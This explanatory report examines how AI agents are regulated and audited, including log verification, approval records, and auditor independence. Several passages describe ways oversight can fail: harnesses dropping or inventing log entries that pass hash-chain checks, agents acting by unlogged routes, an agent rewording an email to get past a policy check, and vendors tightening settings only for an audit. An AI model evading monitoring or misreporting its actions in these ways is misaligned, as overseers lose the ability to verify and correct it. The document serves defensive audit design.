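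One practical reason for self-assessment is that notified bodies need staff who understand AI systems, and there may be too few such people to examine every hiring and credit tool in Europe. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas, but it must first consider whether the notified bodies have the capacity. A vendor that signs a declaration also accepts legal responsibility for compliance, and it must keep the technical file available to the authorities for ten years.

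But the company that most wants the agent to pass decides whether it does, usually before any outsider has examined it. An operator that wants independent evidence about a hiring agent still has to ask for a SOC 2 report or an AIUC-1 certificate, or arrange its own audit.

### The postponed dates

The amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Zhao reports that the high-risk duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Lawmakers delayed the first date by 16 months, from 2 August 2026, and the second by 12 months, from 2 August 2027.

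Their stated reason is that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. That is a reasonable ground for delay, because a vendor can't easily show that it meets a requirement nobody has spelled out. The delay also lets operators use hiring and credit agents without the Act's logging and oversight duties until 2 December 2027. Compliance plans bought before July may have outdated deadlines.

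The delay did not cover every duty. Cobalt (2026), a law firm, stresses that the transparency duties in Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026. Under that article, if an agent talks to people, its vendor must design it so that they are told they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Vendors and operators must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before July, they had to ensure that this understanding was sufficient, so the duty is now easier to meet and harder to enforce.

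### The White House accord and its unnamed auditors

The US federal government has chosen voluntary commitments for the largest developers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord has four layers: each company monitors its models through internal controls, has an internal team check those controls, brings in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess them, and has a committee of independent directors oversee the results.

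The AI Responsibility Accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties, and no agency supervises it. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this light approach with a June order in which the president set up a voluntary scheme for the government itself to examine the most capable models before release.

The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post from December 2026. This order is odd because auditors need criteria, and these auditors may start work a month before the companies have settled even the minimum standards. That would do little harm if the auditors spent the early weeks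 planning. It would matter more if a company announced a favourable result before the standards existed.

The White House also described the auditor's task as monitoring model safety, whereas the accord calls for an assessment of whether the company's controls work. A firm that monitors the models day to day becomes one of those controls, so somebody else should check its work. The White House's wording may just be imprecise, but the contracts will have to specify which job the auditor is hired to do.

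Auditors are among the critics. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules on auditors, partly because careless firms can undercut careful ones. Both pieces come from people who would gain from such rules. Desai's audit firm is already accredited, and requiring accreditation would keep out some of its competitors. The gap they describe is still real, and anyone can confirm it by reading the accord's single page.

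Critics of the accord underrate the argument for keeping it short. National Law Review notes that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, and that a general requirement for effective controls and independent testing may last longer. This is a reason to allow flexibility in how models are tested, but it doesn't justify failing to say whether auditors may check controls they designed, because the answer won't change with the next model. The accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the audit reports, so the public may have to rely on the companies' accounts of what the auditors found.

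Kumari reports in *US AI accord* that the signatories will meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. The developers will therefore write many of the criteria for their own audits, at least at first. The accord leaves room for legislation: "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord places no obligation on the retailer or the vendor. If the model developer signed it, the retailer can ask for whatever the developer's auditor produced, but an audit of the developer's controls would not cover the $200 refund limit.

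### Drafts that may become requirements later

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that companies often adopt voluntarily. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, from February 2026, sets out three lines of work: helping industry develop standards for agents, supporting open protocols, and funding or conducting research into agents' security and identity. It also invited comments on how to secure agents and establish their identity and permissions, but it contains no requirements that an auditor could test.

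NIST's frameworks are not binding, but they still matter because regulators and large buyers often borrow from them, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A bank might copy a NIST recommendation into its supplier questionnaire, and a vendor that wants the bank's business would then have to follow it. An auditor should record this as a contractual requirement and cite the contract as its source, because the vendor owes the duty to the bank, not the government.

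Two NIST drafts from 2026 bear more directly on audits. AI 300-1 concerns documentation, but Zhao notes that it covers only datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. It therefore excludes the refund agent's refund tool, credentials and approval steps, where much of the risk lies. A vendor could follow the draft without ever mentioning the $200 limit. AI 200-2 concerns evaluation and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies for what people care about. For instance, a high score for polite replies would be poor evidence that the agent issues refunds correctly.

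The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working-group draft in which agents obtain permission to act from a separate authorisation server. A customer or employee clicking "confirm" in the agent's chat window does not by itself authorise anything. This principle is useful for the refund agent. Hostile text can manipulate the agent, so its own records should not be the only evidence that someone approved an action.

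The draft also requires audit records to reveal tampering. However, Zhao finds that its minimum fields include the action an agent requested but leave out details that determine the action's effect, such as the recipient. If Zhao is right, a minimal log could show that the refund agent requested a refund but not whether it was for $20 or $2,000.

In an Internet draft, "MUST" in capitals marks what software has to do to conform to the draft. The word creates no legal duty, though a reader who sees it in a sales document could think it does. The working group can still change the draft, so a buyer should ask a vendor that claims to comply which version it means.

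### The UK's assurance roadmap

The British government has tried to build up the supply of auditors before deciding whether to require audits. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK's AI assurance market and values their contribution to the economy at about £1.01 billion in 2024. It suggests their contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes barriers to adopting AI. That condition is hard to meet, so the figure is better read as an ambition than a forecast. Independent firms account for a fairly small part of the market.

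The roadmap does not require any company to commission an audit. The government that wrote it has left office, and GOV.UK now labels the page as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. The label does not show whether the present government has kept the policy, so a retailer should not base a purchase on the programme unless current ministers confirm it.

### Binding duties and voluntary documents compared

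| Document | Whom it binds | From when | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, staff understanding of AI | Vendors and operators of AI systems | Already in force | No |
| EU AI Act, transparency | Mainly vendors; operators for some uses | 2 August 2026 | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses in Annex III | Vendors and operators | 2 December 2027 | Only for some biometric systems |
| EU AI Act, high-risk regulated products | Vendors and operators | 2 August 2028 | Depends on the existing product law |
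| New York City hiring-tool law | Employers that use covered tools | 2023 | Yes, every year |
| White House accord | Nobody in law; six companies made commitments | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Promised, but not enforceable |
| NIST agent initiative and drafts | Nobody | No date | No |
| IETF draft on agent authorisation | Nobody in law | Still a draft | No |
| UK assurance roadmap | Nobody | Published September 2025 | No |

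### The refund agent's duties today

If the retailer sells only in the United States, none of these documents imposes a duty on it concerning the refund agent. Ordinary law still requires it to honour its returns policy, protect customers' data and follow payment rules, whether a person or an agent handles the request. Some states also have their own rules on chatbots, privacy and automated decisions, so the retailer needs to check the rules in each state where it trades.

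If the retailer also serves customers in the EU, the AI Act now requires it to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. A short session for the support team would be a good start, especially if it covered real failures, such as split refunds. The retailer should also make sure customers can tell that they are talking to software. The vendor has the legal duty under the Act to build that notice, but the retailer can easily undo it by giving the agent a human name and deleting the opening message. EU data protection and consumer law also apply.

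The AI Act doesn't require the retailer to keep the refund agent's logs for six months, assign trained people to oversee the agent or commission an audit. The retailer should still keep the logs for that long and assign the overseers. Without logs it can't investigate a disputed refund, and the insurer from the earlier example is unlikely to accept a legal exemption as evidence that the agent works.

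This position could change quickly if, in 2028, a manager added a line to the agent's instructions telling it to judge whether a customer can afford to pay in instalments. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a listed high-risk use, and because it involves profiling, the exemption for narrow tasks would almost certainly not apply. By changing the system's purpose so that it became high-risk, the retailer would become its provider under the Act.

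The customer would then need a risk management system, technical documentation, automatic logging, a conformity assessment and a CE mark before using the feature. It would also have to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. The original vendor would normally have to help by supplying documents and access for testing, but not if it clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. This exemption gives many vendors a reason to include such a restriction in their terms.

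The retailer should therefore look for that sentence before it signs, and require legal review of any change that lets the agent make decisions about credit, jobs or insurance. This review should be part of the same approval process as changes to the refund limit, since editing a single line of text can make either change.

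## Turning claims about an agent into checks against records

Companies make short statements about their agents in sales material and in answers to buyers' questionnaires. A typical one is "A person approves every external email," which an auditor could not test as it stands. "Approves" might mean clicking a button in the agent's chat window, agreeing to a batch of emails each morning or signing in to a separate system. The statement also leaves out the dates and the version of the agent it covers. Zhao sets out a method for turning such statements into checks, and much of the work takes place before anyone opens a log.

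### The four parts of a checkable claim

In this example, a firm's agent reads a folder of documents, summarises them and emails documents to people. To make its statement about external email auditable, the firm has to specify the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed to check the statement and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The table applies these requirements to the firm's claim and to one the retailer might make about its refund agent.

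| Part | The firm's email claim | A refund claim |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | Policy P-7, version 3: a signed-in person must approve each external email with an attachment before the agent sends it | Refund policy, version 6: refunds on one order total at most $200 |
| Actions and period | Emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm, 1–31 March 2026 | Every refund the agent started, January to June |
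| Records and their writers | Agent's log; authorisation server's log of permissions; mail gateway's log of deliveries | Agent's log; refund service's log; payment processor's ledger |
| Decision rule | One email without a valid approval contradicts the claim; support requires a match for every email | One order above $200 contradicts the claim; support requires a complete ledger with no such order |

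The authorisation server issues permissions called grants. Under P-7, each grant must specify the email's recipient and the exact attachment. The server identifies the attachment by its hash, which is a short value computed from the file's contents and changes if the file changes.

The rewritten claim covers less than the firm's shorter original. It leaves out emails without attachments, and it lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once. Both changes are reasonable, but a customer who reads only the original wouldn't know about them, so the firm should publish the two versions side by side.

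The firm and the auditor should agree on the decision rule before they look at the records. Otherwise, a firm that finds an embarrassing email to a contractor could decide that the contractor was not external.

### Supported, contradicted or undecidable

Zhao allows three verdicts on a claim. A claim is supported when the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action followed the policy. It is contradicted when the records show that at least one of those actions broke the policy. In every other case it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

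Suppose the mail gateway shows 1,000 emails in March and the auditor matches 999 of them to valid grants. If the authorisation server's log is complete and holds no grant for the remaining email, the claim is contradicted. If the server lost that part of its log, the claim is undecidable, because the grant may have existed.

This is stricter than an ordinary assurance opinion. If one email in 1,000 were unexplained, an accountant might still conclude that the firm's statement was correct in all material respects. Zhao deliberately leaves out materiality and sampling, which a professional engagement would have to add.

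An operator could also benefit from an undecidable verdict, since losing a log would look better than keeping one that proves a violation. Zhao recommends reporting a lost log as a separate failure. The retailer can also write its policy to require a retrievable approval record for each refund above a certain amount. A missing record then violates the policy, even if the supervisor approved the refund.

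### One claim and five sets of evidence

Zhao constructed the records in the email case for teaching, without running an agent. The case shows how the method works, but not how often real agents break such a policy.

| Evidence | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: settings only | None supplied | None supplied | None supplied | March claim undecidable |
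| B: a matched email | Names a grant | A person approved that recipient and attachment | Delivery of that attachment to that recipient | This email met the policy |
| C: a chat confirmation | A confirmation but no grant | Complete, with no matching grant | Delivery to an outside address | March claim contradicted |
| D: a lost log | No grant and no shared identifier | Lost for that hour | Cannot show approval | Undecidable for this email |
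| E: an extra email | Signed and intact, with no entry for it | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Undecidable for this email |

In state A, the auditor sees only the agent's settings. They include an approval step and let the agent email any address, even though its task involves one outside lawyer. That broad email access is worth reporting, but the settings show only what the agent could do, not what it did in March.

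In state B, the authorisation server logged the approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with the same recipient and attachment. This email passes because three separately written records agree, but the auditor would still have to match all the other emails.

The firm would probably dispute state C. On 6 March the agent emailed an attachment to a press address after somebody clicked "confirm" in its chat window. P-7 requires a grant from the authorisation server, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has none. The email therefore contradicts the claim, although the firm could fairly argue that a person approved the email, and the verdict doesn't show that the user never meant to send it. If the policy had accepted chat confirmations, the auditor still could not have supported the claim, because the only evidence of approval would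 have been the agent's own log.

In state D, the firm lost an hour of the server's log when it moved its storage. The same gap could undermine state C, because if a person could have approved the press email during that hour, the auditor could no longer say that no grant existed. The auditor has to check the dates of any gap before treating a missing record as proof that something didn't happen.

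In state E, the agent's log passes verification but lists three emails, while the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it did not log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a member of staff may have used the account. A record of which program connected to the gateway could show which explanation is right, and the firm should start keeping one.

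All three logs belong to the same firm. Zhao assumes that the team running the agent cannot alter the other two, which is plausible where separate departments run them. In a small company, one administrator might control all three, and agreement among the logs would then prove much less.

### An independent record of every action

Accountants have long checked a company's books against bank statements and letters from its customers. An agent's actions may have no independent record to check against, because the only record may be the one the agent wrote.

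Zhao proves that an agent's log alone cannot show that the agent sent no email without a grant. Suppose the log holds two emails, both with valid grants. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of the log. The auditor reads the same log in both cases, so any rule that relies on that log alone must give the same verdict in both. That verdict can't be "supported", which is wrong in the second history, or "contradicted", which is wrong in the first, so it must be "undecidable". A contradiction is easier to establish, since one authenticated email with no matching grant in a complete log of grants is enough.

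The retailer can use the payment processor's ledger as its independent record. The auditor should compare the ledger with the agent's log in both directions, looking for logged refunds that the processor never paid and payments that the agent never logged.

To check a claim about privacy, the retailer needs an access log written by the order database. The processor's ledger won't help, because no money moves when the agent shows one customer another customer's order.

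### Approval of the exact action

An approval is useful evidence only if it covers what the agent did. Suppose the retailer later lets the agent issue refunds over $200 with a supervisor's approval. The supervisor approves $250 to the customer's card, and the agent then sends $520 to a different card. A log entry reading "refund approved" would look the same whether or not the agent made the approved payment. The approval therefore has to include the arguments of the tool call (the values that determine its effect), and a system other than the agent has to record the approval.

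The technical standards for this are unfinished. The IETF's July 2026 draft on agent authorisation says that mid-task confirmations may need further design work. A separate draft submitted to the IETF would link the request authorised in advance to a fingerprint of the request recorded as sent. In the meantime, the retailer can have the refund service itself request the supervisor's approval and reject any refund whose amount or card differs from what was approved.

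Zhao prefers that a person approve a defined batch of actions. Some companies will conclude that a person should approve each action individually, but Zhao warns that this may make approvers careless. An auditor can check a batch approval just as well as individual ones if the grant lists what it covers.

### Why a signed log can still leave things out

Vendors often offer "tamper-proof logs" as evidence. A common design is the hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, so editing an old entry breaks the links after it. Adding a digital signature shows who supplied the entries. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), on which Zhao's method builds, gives signed logs the top grade for integrity, above hash-chained, append-only and unprotected logs.

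All these protections apply only to entries in the log. If the refund agent pays 100 refunds and logs 99, its software can chain and sign the 99 entries, and every later check of the chain will succeed. The operator could also delete an entry, recompute the chain and sign it again. Regularly giving the latest hash to an outside party would expose that deletion, but not a refund that was never logged, so completeness must be tested separately from integrity.

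In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed that a hash chain can miss false records written by an agent's harness, the code that calls tools on the model's behalf and records the run. They added a hash chain to the record of a coding agent called aider, then made the harness leave out a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. All 28 false records passed the hash-chain check. A second log, which the researchers kept outside the harness, exposed all 28.

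Gaps also appeared without any interference. SWE-agent, another widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Records from 19 of its 28 runs with one model lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. The missing calls never ran, so their absence would have mattered little to an auditor counting completed actions. But it would have misled someone investigating what the model had tried to do, because the records didn't show that anything was missing.

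Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues asked AI models and people to judge whether somebody had altered a record. One model flagged 49% of altered records and 5% of clean ones. Another flagged 85% of altered records but also 42% of clean ones. The human readers, by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered records.

Comparison with the outside log did much better. In a test whose rules the researchers fixed in advance, it found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. They tested only coding agents, on tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not hold for a support agent. An operator could also rewrite the outside log, but it can be checked against the model provider's stored copies, which matched the researchers' own copies exactly for all 708 model calls.

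The retailer probably can't install such a log if the vendor hosts the agent. The agent's default settings are unlikely to provide one either, since Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The payment processor and the mail gateway are more practical sources, because they already record the actions that could cost the retailer money or expose its customers' data.

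### Deciding what the audit covers

Even complete records are evidence only about the agent in scope. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, so the vendor decides which agent to certify and with which tools, data flows and context. He warns that a vague scope such as "the agent" usually means the certificate won't cover what the buyer uses.

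A precise scope can also mislead. Suppose a vendor's certificate covers "Support Agent 4.1, with order lookup and email", but the product also pays refunds through a second agent, which the vendor left out. The certificate is accurate, yet a hurried buyer would still believe that somebody had examined the refunds.

Every audit has to leave something out, so a narrow scope is not in itself a sign of bad faith. The auditor should write down what is in and what is out. For the refund agent, the scope would need to cover:

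- the agent's name and version, with the instructions in force, including the retailer's refund policy;
- the exact model version, and whether the developer can change it without notice;
- each tool and what its credentials allow;
- data flows, including which customer details reach the model developer;
- any sub-agent, meaning another agent to which the first one passes work, and the company that runs it;
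- everything excluded, with the reason.

Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, suggest a similar map that also includes schedules and whoever uses the agent's output. They want auditors to mark any item they can't inspect, such as a hosted agent's private settings, as "unknown" or "not externally verifiable". This is a good rule, because readers will otherwise assume that the auditor checked whatever the report doesn't mention. Levy and Berger tried their approach on only six scenarios of their own, using a prototype auditor that was itself an AI system, so the evidence for their tool is thin.

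Sub-agents are the hardest part to include. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, give the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which of the three agents was at fault. In their design, each party records its own part under a shared identifier, so an auditor can reconstruct the sequence. The design is an individual proposal that the IETF has not endorsed, and it would work only if the airline, the agency and the user's supplier all adopted it. A retailer can get much of the benefit through contracts that require each supplier to log the same conversation number and hand over its records on request.

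### What a log entry must contain

A log can include every action and still be useless. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that records a database call without the query or the result, so an auditor knows the call happened but not what it did. They also show that if a policy depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, nobody can determine whether the agent followed the policy, however many entries there are.

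The first seven rows below list the information that the IETF draft requires. Checking the refund claims would also require the information in the last four rows. The most important of these additions is the set of arguments, which the draft omits, as noted earlier.

| Information | Example from the refund agent | In the draft's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | Support agent, production account | Yes |
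| Person or system it acts for | The customer's account | Yes, where there is one |
| Tool or resource | Refund service | Yes |
| Action requested and decision | Refund, allowed | Yes |
| Time and shared identifier | 14:05:10, conversation 71822 | Yes |
| Risk status that affected the decision | Account flagged for frequent returns | Yes |
| Later withdrawal of permission, and cause | Refund rights suspended after a complaint | Yes |
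| Arguments that set the effect | $80, order 5512, original card | No |
| Permission relied on | Grant number, approver and policy version | No, only the decision |
| Result | Paid, with the processor's reference | No |
| Configuration | Versions of the model, instructions and refund limit | No |

The agent should log refused and repeated attempts as well as successful ones. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent whose email fails a policy check. The agent changes the wording, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log holds only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule.

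### The case against logging everything

Fuller logs can create privacy and security risks. Customers tell a support agent their addresses, their money troubles and sometimes their medical reasons for returning a product. Keeping 200,000 such conversations a month exposes more of this information to theft and to snooping by employees. EU data protection law also requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and do not claim to have resolved it.

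A retailer can log much less data if it starts from the claim being checked. To check refund totals, an auditor needs order numbers, amounts and payment references, but not the conversation. A draft format submitted to the IETF in February 2026 covers tool calls, messages and the model's reasoning traces, which is far more than the refund claim requires. Access tokens, which let the agent use a tool, should stay out of logs altogether because a thief could reuse them. The IETF draft recommends logging an identifier or a hash instead.

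A hash lets an auditor confirm that two attachments are identical without reading either, but someone who hashes a list of likely email addresses can often find which one matches a hash in the log. The retailer should therefore treat hashed customer details as personal data and restrict access to them.

Delay is a weaker objection. Nian and colleagues report that their program for checking and recording each tool call before it runs added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, which customers wouldn't notice when a model takes a second or more to reply. However, the researchers were testing a program they had built themselves, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At one tool call per conversation, that rate would hold up 2,400 legitimate actions a month at the retailer. A retailer that recorded calls without blocking them would avoid this problem.

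Storage is cheap at this scale. The outside log that Dai and colleagues kept took up between 1.08 and 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. If each conversation produced 100 kilobytes of records, the refund agent would generate about 20 gigabytes a month, and at those ratios an outside log would add at most 56 gigabytes. Staff time to compare the records and investigate mismatches would cost much more.

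Vendors may also object that logs reveal trade secrets, such as their instructions to the model or their rules for spotting fraud. This objection is fair when a buyer wants a complete copy of the logs, but it is a poor reason to withhold the amount and recipient of a refund, which reveal nothing about how the product works. If a claim depends on the instructions, the vendor can show them to the auditor in confidence and give the buyer only a version number and a hash.

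The retailer should therefore log every refund, email and order lookup in full and keep those entries for the six months recommended earlier. It can delete the text of ordinary conversations much sooner, unless the customer has complained.

### What no record can show

Some claims can't be checked even when every log is complete. A grant shows that someone signed in to a particular account and approved a particular action, but it doesn't show whether the person read or understood the request, or who is legally responsible for the result. An action that avoided every recorded route also won't appear in any record.

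Rules about meaning are difficult to check for a different reason. Software can check that no refund exceeded $200, but checking that "the agent never reveals information that could identify a customer" takes judgement, because a delivery date and the name of a small town might be enough to identify someone. A person would have to read a sample of messages, and two careful readers might disagree.

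Timestamps can give an auditor reason to suspect careless approvals. If a supervisor approves 40 refunds in two minutes, the log holds 40 valid approvals at an average of three seconds each. It is hard to believe the supervisor considered them properly, but the log doesn't prove inattention, and a slower supervisor may have been just as inattentive. To test whether the supervisor is paying attention, the retailer would have to add a refund request that any attentive person should refuse and see whether the supervisor stops it.

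## Choosing an auditor and judging its independence

An auditor with complete records can still write a careless or dishonest report, so the retailer also has to decide who should examine its refund agent. The usual advice is to choose someone independent. Under accountants' professional codes, an auditor is either independent or not, depending on money and relationships. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider this too crude for agents. They point to the UK government's 2026 risk toolkit for public-sector AI, which recommends testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they must be. An outside firm might depend on the vendor for next year's fee. It might also miss faults simply because its testing tool runs on the same language model as the agent.

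### The available auditors

The retailer's own internal audit team is the cheapest choice and often the best informed. It knows the returns policy, can open the order records without negotiating a contract and can check refunds every week. But if the team reports to the executive who launched the agent, it may hesitate to report that the agent has overpaid customers. Having the team report to the board would help, though outsiders would still have to rely on the company's own account of the result.

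Vendors usually choose the outside firm themselves, as they do for SOC 2 and AIUC-1. This is efficient because one report can serve hundreds of customers. But Zeltser warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" work have already threatened the credibility of SOC reports.

A buyer, an insurer or a regulator can appoint the auditor instead. The auditor then risks less by reporting a bad result, but it may have trouble getting access. A retailer with one contract among 300 can't easily make the vendor open its records, and the vendor couldn't host 300 separate audits. An insurer that covers many of those customers could send one auditor for all of them. A regulator could compel access, but none of the laws described earlier gives a regulator that role for a refund agent.

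The retailer also has a conflict of interest if it commissions an attestation on its own deployment for its insurer, as suggested earlier, because it pays the firm that judges it.

The remaining option is to have an AI system audit the agent. It could read all 200,000 conversations a month, far more than a human team could, but it may share the agent's weaknesses.

### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

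The best experiment on who should choose and pay the auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on two years of audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996, Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified firm, which the plant hires and pays. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certification. Despite these rules, auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about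 40,000.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two regions and randomly placed about half of them in a new system, which differed from the old one in four ways:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it;
- auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool;
- engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit;
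- in the second year, pay depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported readings within the legal limit, and many of the false figures sat just below it. The new system cut false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems, so the new system can't have succeeded simply by attracting more honest firms.

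Plants in the new system also cut their pollution, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system received the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor could accept a higher fee without doing more work, and re-checks would achieve little if plants could still reward lenient firms with next year's contract. The results persuaded the regulator to issue new guidelines in 2015 that require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research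 network to which the four researchers belong.

Agent audits could copy much of this. Re-checking refunds should be easier than re-measuring smoke, because a second auditor who matches the same orders to the same payment ledger should get the same total. Adversarial tests are harder to repeat because the agent's behaviour varies, so a second tester would have to repeat each attempt many times and compare the failure rates.

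Plants in both groups knew the audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution controls properly for the day. A vendor could likewise tighten an agent's settings for the week of the test, so the auditor should compare those settings with the ones used in production before and after the test. Failing an audit has milder consequences for a vendor, because a retailer can usually do no more than switch vendors, whereas Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity.

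### AIUC's combined roles

AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits its auditors, tests agents, issues certificates, and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. Zeltser reports that one critic, Zack Korman, sees conflicts of interest at every step. Such conflicts could arise because easier requirements could win AIUC more customers, and because every failed test delays both a certificate and an insurance sale.

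Zeltser draws a comparison with credit ratings, where companies that issue bonds pay the agencies that rate them. This arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

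AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them the opposite incentive, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. In Orrick's *Who Is Accountable for AI?* (2025), co-founder Rune Kvist presents the certificate and the insurance as two ways to build confidence between agent companies and their customers. Orrick is not a neutral source, since one of the law firm's partners helped create the standard.

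The founders have a good argument that rating agencies could not make. An insurer that pays for bad refunds has a reason to fail an agent that issues them, and its claims data would show which requirements prevent losses. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that compulsory liability insurance is better than letting companies that develop the most advanced models choose their own safety auditors, because insurers would have their own capital at stake.

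But the argument weakens as AIUC's share of the losses shrinks. TBPN Digest (2026), a secondhand summary and so weak evidence, says that AIUC designs its policies with traditional insurers. AIUC, a start-up that had raised $15 million, could hardly cover many large claims alone. If a partner carried 95% of a $1 million loss, AIUC would lose $50,000, which it might earn back by certifying a few more vendors.

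Insurance also covers only certain harms. According to TBPN Digest, companies specify their three to five main risks and buy cover for those. If a vendor's policy covers only data leaks, its agent could reject valid refund requests for a year without costing the insurer anything.

None of this makes AIUC's test results worthless, but the retailer should ask who carries the losses, how much AIUC keeps and whether the policy covers wrong refunds. If it can't get an answer, it should disregard the insurance argument and treat the certificate like any other vendor-paid certificate.

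### The allegations against Delve

IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an information security standard. The whistleblower also accused Delve of sending customers to audit firms that rubber-stamped the reports. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, which draws on an article in the business magazine Inc., says the allegations involve hundreds of customers. Delve has disputed some of the claims, and Mondaq's article describes the situation as still unfolding.

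It says that such practices are probably not the norm, but that nobody can tell how widespread they are. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may themselves face liability.

A buyer can take precautions without deciding whether the allegations are true. If one company collects a vendor's evidence and also introduces the auditor, the auditor may depend on that company for dozens of future clients. The retailer should ask how the vendor found its auditor, and whether the auditor took evidence directly from the vendor's systems or accepted a prepared file. Mondaq also suggests being curious when dozens or hundreds of companies all report zero incidents.

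### Three grades of independence

Financial ties are only one kind of tie that can affect an auditor's independence. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, which technical components the auditor shares with the agent, and who could alter the evidence without detection.

| Grade | Control of the auditor | Shared components | Evidence |
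|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model version, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Ordinary logs, which the agent can't edit but the company hosting it can |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | Different model family, supplier and tools; at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
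| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from hardware that proves which program produced them |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator earns a 3 for control, but the overall grade is 0 if that auditor uses the agent's own model to read the agent's own account of its work. Ghanem and Al-Bander reason that anyone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only to influence the auditor, exploit a weakness that both systems share, or change the evidence. If a vendor won't disclose which model its agent runs on, the auditor can't score above 1 for shared components.

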